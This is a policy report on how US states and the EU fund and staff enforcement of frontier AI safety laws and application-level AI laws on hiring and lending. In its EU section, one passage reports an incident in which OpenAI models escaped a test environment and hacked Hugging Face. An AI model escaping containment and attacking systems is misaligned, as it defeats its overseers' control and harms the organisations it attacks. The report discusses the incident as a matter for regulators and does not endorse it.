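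The office gets no funding for investigations. That will hardly matter if the analysts are right to expect little investigative work, and if they are wrong, the gap would be cheap to fill. At the note's rate of pay, a full-time lawyer costs about $115,000 a year before overheads, so two lawyers for investigations would cost about $231,000.

Penalties are an uncertain source of funding. A violation can cost a business up to $20,000, so three violations at the maximum would bring in more than the whole appropriation, but Armstrong and Vivek could not estimate how much the state would collect. The attorney general has to bring cases before he can win any penalties, and most businesses will get a cure period first. If they use it to comply, the law will have worked without raising any money.

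California's Department of Justice said it could not take on SB 53 without more money, while Colorado's analysts assumed that the attorney general could handle complaints within the existing budget. These assessments differ partly because the early version of SB 53 required the California department to set up a reporting system, review every developer's incident report and publish an annual report. Colorado's attorney general can limit investigations to the complaints his staff have time for. Compulsory duties can draw staff away from optional work, but they also give an office a stronger case for new money.

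### How Illinois moves the cost to developers

Illinois goes further than New York in making developers pay. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires the state's emergency agency to estimate the cost of administering the act each year and charge every large frontier developer its share. If the estimate is too low, the agency adds the shortfall to a later bill. For example, if it charges developers $1 million in total but spends $1.2 million, it can add the missing $200,000 to the next year's charges. The agency's other programmes might have to cover the gap for a few months, but the developers must eventually repay it.

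As in New York, the attorney general's funding is less secure. Developers pay their fees to the emergency agency, and the act doesn't say whether the agency must pass on any of the money. This matters more in Illinois because the attorney general there must review every incident report as well as bring the lawsuits. If the fees don't cover this work, the attorney general is required to review the reports without dedicated funding. Under those conditions, a frontier law is most likely to displace other cases.

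Illinois directs penalties under the act to one of the attorney general's own funds, the Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. The act doesn't reserve the money for frontier cases, so a $1 million penalty from a developer might help pay for enforcing other laws if the fund's rules allow it. That would be rare for a frontier law. The money would also take years to arrive, since the developers' audit and framework duties begin only in 2028 and a lawsuit would have to follow.

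The yearly audits take a larger part of the cost off the state. The auditor, who must have experience in frontier model safety, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, examines its internal controls and describes any important departures. State officials only have to read the finished report. To do the audits itself, the state would need people who could examine confidential documents and question engineers at several companies every year.

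The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. The act limits this by barring either company from having a financial interest in the other and by barring the developer from making payment depend on the result. But it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the following year. If state officials don't trust the reports, they will have to repeat some of the work, and the state will pay part of the cost.

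Audits may also make hiring harder for state agencies. Few people have worked on the safety of frontier models, and audit firms will need some of them while New York and Illinois are setting up their new systems. Developers can pay audit firms well, so the firms can offer higher salaries than a state agency. California dropped its own audit requirement before SB 53 passed, so for now the demand for auditors comes mainly from Illinois.

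Illinois's law on AI in employment, HB 3773, has no similar charge on employers. If developers cover the full cost of the frontier law, the Department of Human Rights neither gains nor loses money.

### New money, new staff and what is missing

The table lists the new resources for each law and its unfunded share. California's figures appear in both chambers' budget plans. "Unknown" does not mean zero, since an agency may have received money through its ordinary budget.

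| Law and enforcer | New money | New staff | Unfunded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: Department of Justice | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year, from the general fund | 8 | None, by the department's own 2025 estimate |
| California SB 53: Office of Emergency Services | $618,000 a year from the general fund | 2 | None if two people are enough; about 70% if the work costs $2 million a year |
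| New York RAISE Act: DIGIT | $10.4 million budget; developers must cover the running costs | First full-time employee announced in September 2026; total unknown | Probably none once DIGIT has hired its staff |
| New York RAISE Act: attorney general | Unknown; the developers' assessment probably does not apply | Unknown | Unknown |
| Illinois SB 315: emergency agency | Fees from developers to cover the full cost; amount unknown | Unknown | None by design |
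| Illinois SB 315: attorney general | Penalties go to one of the office's funds; any other money unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Colorado SB 26-189: attorney general | $46,190, once, from the general fund | 0.4 for one year | None for rulemaking, by the final estimate; 100% for investigations |
| California privacy regulations: attorney general | None labelled for automated decisions in the Assembly's plan | None labelled | Unknown |
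| California privacy regulations: Privacy Protection Agency | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Illinois HB 3773: Department of Human Rights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| California employment regulations and SB 1120; New York City Local Law 144 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

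## How the European Union divides its AI Act staff

The European Union's AI Act contains both frontier safety rules and application-level rules, which are mostly enforced by separate staff. European Commission staff supervise the companies that develop general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The two kinds of work have overlapped more since July 2026, when an amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some AI products as well as models. The Commission estimated that the extra work would need 53 full-time staff, and planned to move 15 of them from existing jobs.

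### Models in Brussels, most products in the capitals

The act distinguishes general-purpose models from systems, which are products that use AI, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts CVs. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Each of the 27 member states must name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules on most systems. These authorities check products already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines. Each state also names a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before companies can sell them.

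The head of the AI Office can't tell a Spanish inspector to drop a case against a recruiter and read a developer's risk assessment instead. American states have no such barrier inside an attorney general's office. The Spanish inspector could still apply for a job in Brussels, and the Commission's staffing plan for the AI Office included five experts on loan from national governments. Each loan would temporarily take an expert from a national administration, though not necessarily one that enforces the AI Act.

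The model rules also cover more than catastrophic risk. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. Some of the staff who enforce the EU's version of a frontier safety law therefore work on copyright.

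### How many people supervise AI companies

The Commission formally set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024). Besides supervising companies, the office drafts guidance and secondary legislation, helps to set up testing programmes for new products, coordinates the national authorities and works with other countries. Its total headcount is therefore a poor guide to its enforcement capacity.

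Two of its units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks. Politis reported that the two had 71 staff between them in late July 2026. In the same week, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the safety unit at 36 people, which would leave about 35 for regulation and compliance. The safety unit had about 40 people by late September, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The difference is small and the later figure is rounded, so the unit may have gained a few recruits or not grown at all.

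The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The Commission had requested the same number of new staff in November 2025, in the financial statement attached to its proposed amendment. If these are the same posts, the Commission requested them to supervise AI systems, not to strengthen its supervision of models. Politis also reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. These may largely be the same posts, so adding the two figures would probably count many of them twice.

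| Date | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Staff the Commission said it would need to supervise more AI systems | 53: 38 new and 15 moved from other work |
| Late July 2026 | Unit for the most advanced models | 36 |
| Late July 2026 | Both enforcement units | 71 |
| 31 July 2026 | Additional staff announced for the AI Office | 38 |
| September 2026 | Unit for the most advanced models | About 40 |
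| During 2027 | Further posts expected in both units | About 40 |

Even by the lowest count, the AI Office's safety unit has several times as many staff as the ten posts California's governor proposed for SB 53. The AI Office also has a harder job. California can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but the AI Office can evaluate a model, demand access to its source code and order the developer to withdraw the model. Its systemic-risk rules also cover more models than the American laws.

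*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) judges the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. It cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills 40 posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, some of whom will work on chatbots and online platforms. The 160 figure is one organisation's recommendation, but it suggests that the office has no model supervisors to spare for other work.

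### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies, but she said the Commission had left some developers out because it had already been talking closely with them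 for months.

In its first month of enforcement, the AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. It probably wrote to fewer companies about security, since only a few developers make the most advanced models. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided effort, one would expect an office to start with missing summaries because they are easy to spot and count, but the AI Office also sent questions about security.

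Sending a letter to 30 companies takes the office little more work than sending it to one, but reading the answers takes far longer, and evaluating a model takes longer still. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, with the same maximum as for other breaches of the model rules, according to Euractiv. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the office prefers to settle questions through what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only where these fail. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which delays some of the office's work for another year.

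One of the AI Office's first problems arose in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the New York Times article in Uuk's newsletter, the incident's legal status is unclear because the act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement of the act is "not on the level" he would like. Some of that shortfall comes from the wording of the law, which the AI Office cannot change by hiring more staff.

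### National authorities that started late

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of official websites, draft laws and press reports, found that one week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced theirs and 21 had not submitted a national law to put the act into effect. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's public list included only eight countries' single points of contact, the authorities that deal with the public and with other countries. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities, but a rejected job applicant in one of those countries could not have used the list to find out where to complain.

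The act requires each government to give its authorities sufficient technical, financial and human resources and the necessary infrastructure, but it does not set a minimum number of inspectors. A government can therefore name an authority on time, staff it with two people and argue that two are sufficient, at least until the duties for high-risk systems begin and complaints arrive.

The 14 national plans that the survey could find relied mostly on existing institutions, often several in one country. This saves the time needed to create an agency, but it adds AI work to offices that already have other duties. Novelli and colleagues saw difficulties with Germany's options. The Federal Network Agency already regulates infrastructure and enforces the EU's Digital Services Act on online platforms, while a data protection authority knows privacy law but might not cover the rest of the AI Act.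 They favoured a "competence center" inside an experienced regulator, where lawyers and computer scientists from different backgrounds would work together on particular cases, but they expected it to have trouble recruiting technical staff. If a German inspector has no time for a hiring case, the cause is more likely to be work on online platforms or telephone networks than work on frontier models.

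The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the act against EU institutions' own use of AI and does not supervise model developers. In a speech to members of the European Parliament, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) said that the EDPS had created a separate AI Act unit, moved officers into it from other units and recruited others with help from Parliament in the budget negotiations. An EDPS survey found that EU bodies' potentially high-risk systems were concentrated in employment and in security and justice. So the AI rules did take staff from existing enforcement, presumably of data protection law, but they were application-level rules. Wiewiórowski did not say how many officers moved, and the effect on data protection cases may have been slight.

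### What moved to the AI Office

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 and changing who supervises what. Under the amendment, the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

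National authorities still supervise several areas even where these conditions apply. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists them as regulated products, certain high-risk uses, law enforcement, border management, the courts and some systems in financial institutions. National authorities also supervise organisations outside the developer's group that only use the system.

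If a start-up in Lisbon builds a CV-sorting tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a hotel chain, the Portuguese authority supervises both companies and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI built and sold the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, unless one of the exceptions applied. The Portuguese authority would still supervise the hotel chain. National authorities therefore remain responsible for most employers and lenders, while the AI Office supervises the products that large developers sell under their own names.

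For those products, the AI Office has to do the ordinary work of a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, lists tasks such as requesting training data and source code, supervising tests in real-world conditions, handling serious incidents and complaints, and imposing fines. In some cases the office must also assess a product before the company can sell it. It may also run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test new products under supervision.

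### Fifteen people from other work

The Commission's estimate that the new work needs 53 staff is the most direct official evidence on whether the two kinds of rule compete, because it covers both new posts and existing staff who would have to move. The AI Office said it could redeploy only 15 people and would need 38 more, since its staff were "currently fully allocated" to putting the AI Act into effect on time. By the measure used for the American states, the unfunded share is 15 out of 53, or about 28%.

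The new work concerns AI products, and some of the staff who would move to it might otherwise have helped to supervise models. If the redeployment weakens enforcement, it may well be enforcement of the frontier safety rules, which is the reverse of what critics of frontier laws fear.

The 15 staff the Commission planned to move were five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, five permanent officials, three contract staff for the sandbox, and two people to manage computer systems and administration, so they probably do not include the office's model evaluators. A lawyer who drafts requests for information could work on either a chatbot or a model, while a specialist in biological weapons risk would be little help with complaints about a search engine. The loss would therefore affect the office's legal work most.

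The estimate is also inconsistent, because its section on staff gives 38 new posts while a note to its budget table provides for 48 additional contract and seconded staff. If the office gets money for 48, it can replace ten of the staff it moves, and the unfunded share falls to 5 out of 53, or about 9%. The Commission also made the estimate before Parliament and the member states settled the final text, which added companies in the same group and a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

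The Commission expected the change to cost about €11.9 million over 2026 and 2027. It planned to take this from elsewhere in the EU budget, mostly by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the development and use of AI. Hiring the new supervisors therefore reduces what the EU can spend on promoting AI, but not the budgets of national authorities. Nearly all of the supervisors would be on contract or on loan. Under the amendment's preamble, the office should have enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical knowledge, but only subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it could still receive less than it needs.

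The timing will ease the competition at first, because high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027 and the new staff may have some time to work on models before then. But other product work has already started. The ban on AI-generated intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces it to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The AI Office is responsible for chatbots that run on their own developer's model. It could receive a large number of complaints about such images in the same week as a report that a developer had lost control of a model. Its managers would then have to choose which team gets the lawyers, as New York's attorney general might with her new AI unit.

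The Commission argues that combining the work will save effort. Staff who have evaluated a model will already understand much of a chatbot built on it, and national authorities, which struggle to hire specialists, can concentrate on other cases. This is plausible when the same company develops both the model and the product. But the Commission was defending its own proposal, and it did not estimate whether the saving would make up for the 15 people it planned to move.

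Exclusive authority is risky because the AI Office and national regulators can't take over each other's cases when one of them is busy. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed a partial remedy for large platforms and search engines. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it would have let the authority in the provider's home country act if the Commission had not opened proceedings over the same violation. Member states were also wary of the transfer, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft by national governments that put more restrictions on the Commission.

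### Two supervisors for one product

The Portuguese authority in the earlier example may find that the CV-sorting tool ranks women lower and suspect that the underlying model is the cause. The start-up can't explain the model because it only rents access to it. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

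A national hiring case can thus benefit from model supervision, since the AI Office may already hold the developer's documentation. But the request also gives the office work with a deadline, whereas it can usually choose when to evaluate a model. If ten national authorities each sent two requests in a month, the office would have to prepare 20 answers before returning to a planned evaluation. The high-risk duties have not begun, so this extra work is at least a year away.

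The two levels also share outside experts. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists supports the AI Office and can advise national authorities on request. For a small country, this is a cheap way to get expertise it couldn't hire. The members have other jobs, so a large model evaluation could leave them less time for a national case. The Omnibus simplifies the fees that governments pay for this help and aligns them with what the Commission pays, so at least neither side has a price advantage.

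National authorities meet in a subgroup of the European AI Board, where member states are represented and the AI Office is an observer. They can exchange methods there and avoid investigating the same product twice. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, can also ask a market surveillance authority for documents on high-risk systems. These exchanges all take staff time, and a country with several part-time AI regulators will need more exchanges than a country with one.

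A single product can fall under more than one team. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the Commission's platform team oversees it under the Digital Services Act, while the AI Office oversees both the product and its model. Uuk's newsletter summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments. She notes that a developer's AI Act documentation for a model can inform the platform team's assessment but cannot replace it.

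### Why the model rules came first

The AI Office's powers over models and the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally both due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date for the models but delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months. The EU may have done this because model supervision had used up the staff, because the high-risk rules were not ready to apply, or because governments and companies wanted them later.

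The first explanation is weak for the national authorities, because the AI Office employs none of their staff. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes their delays mainly to domestic causes, which in France, Luxembourg and Germany were unrelated to frontier models. French ministries and agencies reportedly spent months settling which authority would get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining the government's bill at the deadline. In Germany, early elections in 2025 slowed the work.

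Supervising models could have slowed the Commission's work on the high-risk rules. When the Commission proposed delaying those rules in November 2025, it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, how companies should meet the requirements and how they should report serious incidents. Its code of practice for general-purpose models was already in use. If the same lawyers worked on both, they probably put the models first, and the statement that AI Office staff were fully occupied is consistent with this. Confirming it would require a record of who worked on which document.

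The second explanation has more support. In its proposal, the Commission blames late national authorities, a shortage of bodies to test products, and missing technical standards and guidance. The final regulation's preamble gives much the same reasons. A standard turns a broad duty, such as making a system accurate and robust, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. European standardisation organisations write these standards, so neither the AI Office nor a national inspector could simply have finished them sooner.

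Late national authorities can't fully explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties, because it let other rules begin without them. The ban on practices such as social scoring has applied since February 2025, six months before countries had to name an enforcer. Duties to label chatbots and deepfakes began in August 2026, although national authorities supervise many of the companies concerned. The high-risk duties differed because they depended on detailed standards. The model rules did not have this problem, since developers could follow the code of practice.

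Governments and companies also had political reasons to want a delay. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that it would save businesses, administrations and the public €297 million to €433 million. The New York Times article in Uuk's newsletter also reports that fears about competitiveness slowed the act's implementation. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but the vote is a poor measure of support for the delay alone because the package also contained the popular ban on AI-generated intimate images.

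Industry complained about more than the timetable. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a statement for European AI start-ups and smaller firms, objects to duplicate paperwork and "inconsistent enforcement across Member States". A company with that complaint might want a later start or, equally, one well-staffed regulator in Brussels.

Missing standards are the best explanation for why the EU postponed the high-risk duties and not others, and politics helps explain why it chose to wait instead of starting with guidance alone. The Commission did not compare these options in a formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy alternatives worth testing. The delay also removed pressure from governments that had not yet staffed their authorities. A government that wanted weaker rules could have helped cause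 the postponement by being late, although the French, Luxembourg and German cases look more like ordinary administrative trouble.

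## What enforcement each kind of law has produced

New York City barely enforced its law on hiring software in the two years before any American frontier safety law took effect, so a frontier law can't have caused the weak enforcement. In Colorado, a lawsuit and the legislature's repeated rewrites have so far kept the attorney general from enforcing an AI law. Frontier safety laws have produced little visible enforcement either. California's SB 53 appears to have led to no public lawsuit in its first eleven months.

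The same test of timing applies to the other application-level laws. The table gives the dates for each.

| Application-level law | Enforcement possible from | First frontier duties in the state | Does the enforcer have frontier duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | January 2027 | No |
| California SB 1120, on health insurance | January 2025 | January 2026 | No |
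| California employment regulations | October 2025 | January 2026 | No |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | January 2027 | No |
| California privacy regulations on ADMT | January 2027 | January 2026 | The attorney general does; the Privacy Protection Agency does not |
| Colorado's 2024 law and its 2026 replacement | Not before a court rules in xAI's case | None | No |

### Two complaints in two years

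Local Law 144 has the longest enforcement record. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had held roundtables and sent out guidance, and few people had complained.

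The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, searched call-centre records and made test complaints by phone. The auditors also repeated the department's earlier review of 32 companies.

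New York's general helpline, 311, misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It advised one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received only two real complaints about hiring software in the whole period, Hoodline (2026) reports. If everyone who complained had phoned, and 311 had misrouted them at the same rate, two complaints would mean about eight attempts. That is still very few for a city with millions of workers, so misrouting only partly explains why there were so few complaints. Most applicants probably didn't know that software had scored them.

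The review of companies also missed a great deal. The department read the bias audits that the 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, involving matters such as the quality of the bias audit, the independence of the person who did it, and how the company had published it. An investigation might not confirm all of them. The department's review could not have caught employers that skipped the audit altogether, because it took the companies from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published one.

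The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to give the department technical advice, and the department had a formal workbook for investigations. Its reviewers used neither when deciding whether a company had broken the law, according to DLA Piper.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the auditors had found, though Timko and Schmidt say it may look at some of them.

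A shortage of resources mattered in New York City. The city gave an agency a law on an unfamiliar subject without funding any staff to enforce it, and enforcement was weak, much as the argument about competing laws implies for any unfunded duty. But the department had no frontier duties then and still has none. Several of the faults would also have taken little work to fix. Correcting the helpline's instructions takes a few days, and asking another city office for advice takes less. It is less clear whether a lack of resources caused the missed violations. Enough trained reviewers might have caught them, but so might the existing reviewers if they had followed the workbook.

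### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the bias audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The resulting paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), covers 391 employers. Of these, 18 had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

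Employers in the other 95% may still have been following the law. An employer has nothing to post if it doesn't use such software or if its software falls outside the city's narrow definition. Some employers may have sent their notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or fall outside it, a problem the paper calls "null compliance." When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

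Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. Local Law 144 doesn't limit how unequal a tool's results may be, but US discrimination law has a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. A published ratio of 0.7 could therefore help a rejected applicant sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it.

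The city could in theory fine such an employer up to $547,500 a year, but with two complaints in two years, the chance of paying that was close to zero. A discrimination suit could cost far more, so a company with a bad audit was safest saying nothing about it.

The Cornell sample leans towards professional jobs because the researchers drew most of it from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Restaurants and warehouses might behave differently.

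Whether more investigators could have settled some of these cases depends on the department's powers. *Null Compliance* says that the law does not let the department open its own investigations or demand documents. The state's auditors disagreed, saying that the law allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can subpoena evidence. If the auditors are right, an investigator could ask an employer for its software vendor contract and hiring instructions, and learn within weeks whether the law applies. That work takes staff, so a lack of staff partly explains the department's passivity, even though the narrow definition would still have left many employers outside the law.

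### What the city has changed

The department is growing quickly under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), from May 2026, describes a budget of $78.5 million and 181 new posts by the 2029 fiscal year. The department then had 409 staff and permission for 561, so it had 152 empty posts and money for more investigators than it had been able to hire.

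WilmerHale expects the department's new Research and Analytics Division to help with complicated, data-dependent investigations, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that relies on enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

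A bill from council member Julie Won, which went to committee in May 2026, would fix the complaints problem more directly. It would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with its own online portal for complaints, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). But the office would take only complaints under consumer protection laws, according to the same summary, so the council might have to widen the bill before a rejected job applicant could use the portal.

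Local Law 144 may still be a low priority for the department. In his May testimony, Levine described actions against more than a dozen companies, including $5 million from three delivery apps and $1.5 million from fast-food franchisees. None of them concerned hiring software. He planned to use the first new posts to start implementing major new laws. Since then, the department's work has grown to include a ban on personalised pricing and proposed rules on hidden fees and customer-service chatbots. A settlement over delivery workers' pay gives them money directly, and a commissioner can announce the amount, whereas a fine for an unaudited hiring tool helps applicants only indirectly. If the department moves investigators from Local Law 144 to other laws, it will be to these laws on pay and prices.

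### Colorado's law before the courts

Colorado's first AI law, an application-level law, went unenforced for reasons that had little to do with staff. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. According to Regulatory Oversight, it was much more demanding than the state's current law. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a protected group. Deployers also had to assess their systems' impact every year, and a company that discovered discrimination had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

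The law was due to take effect in February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, legislators considered repealing it, but a Senate committee stopped the repeal bill on 21 August, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008 Fiscal Note* (2025). The legislature instead delayed the law until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI mainly argued that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also argued that the law burdened trade between states and denied companies due process and equal protection.

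The US Justice Department asked to join xAI's side two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under the president's December 2025 order, and that Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named. The department argued that Colorado was violating equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The court let the department join, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

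Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser can't enforce the state's AI Act until a court rules on an injunction that xAI will request once he has finished his rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already sceptical of the law. On 24 April, he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, and the judge agreed three days later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that nobody can be penalised or investigated for anything done up to 14 days after the injunction ruling.

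The order left legislators about two weeks to change the law before their session ended on 13 May, the Denver Gazette (2026) reported. They replaced the law with SB 26-189, which requires notices, explanations and human review instead of the broad duty of care and yearly assessments. The order also covers legislation that amends the 2024 law, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff. If the 14-day protection carries over to the new law, an employer who sends no notices in January 2027 may never pay a penalty for that month.

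Staffing played little visible part in this. Legislators twice chose to weaken or postpone the law, and a lawsuit led to the order that stopped enforcement. However, almost two years after Polis signed the law, the attorney general's rules were still unfinished, and the legislature had not funded any staff to write them. A better-staffed office might have had rules ready by early 2026, and the court might then have ruled sooner. But finished rules would not have prevented the lawsuit, because xAI and the Justice Department objected to the law itself.

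There is no public figure for what the attorney general's office has spent defending the law. The cost is probably small so far, because only 18 days passed between the lawsuit and the pause. The judge granted the pause partly to avoid "the costs of litigating," according to MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026). A full-time lawyer costs the office roughly $115,000 a year, so two lawyers working only on this case for those 18 days would have cost about $11,000. If the coming dispute over the injunction occupied the same two lawyers full-time for six months, it would cost about $115,000, or two and a half times what the legislature provided for writing the rules.

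A frontier developer can also take up enforcers' time in a state with no frontier law by suing, as xAI has. Its lawsuit gives the office more work on the state's application-level law before the office can bring any cases under it.

### Illinois without final rules

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, covers AI that has a discriminatory effect and bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. The law requires notices but leaves their timing and content to the Department of Human Rights.

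The department's draft rules would require employers to notify current staff every year and within 30 days of adopting a new system, tell candidates in the job advertisement, name the tool and its vendor, and keep records for four years, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department published the draft for comment and scheduled a hearing, then postponed the hearing in early June. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported in August that the whole rulemaking had been on hold as of 16 June.

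A staff shortage could explain the delay, but so could objections from employers or fear of a federal lawsuit like the one in Colorado. Illinois's frontier law is an unlikely cause, because it gives this department no work and doesn't impose duties until January 2027.

In the meantime, an employer that gives no notice is plainly breaking the law, but the department would struggle to show that a vague or late notice violates it. The ban on discrimination doesn't depend on the rules, so an applicant who thinks software rejected her because of her race can already file a complaint. The first year's results are weak evidence of how well this works. Illinois law normally gives the department 365 days to investigate a complaint, so it could still be investigating one filed in January 2026. There is apparently no public count of complaints about AI.

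### Cases under older laws

Enforcers can pursue harm from AI without an AI law. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, under the state's consumer protection law and laws against discrimination in lending. Her office alleged that Earnest's model scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest agreed to test its models and adopt written controls on their use. Colorado's 2024 law would have placed much the same duties on lenders in advance.

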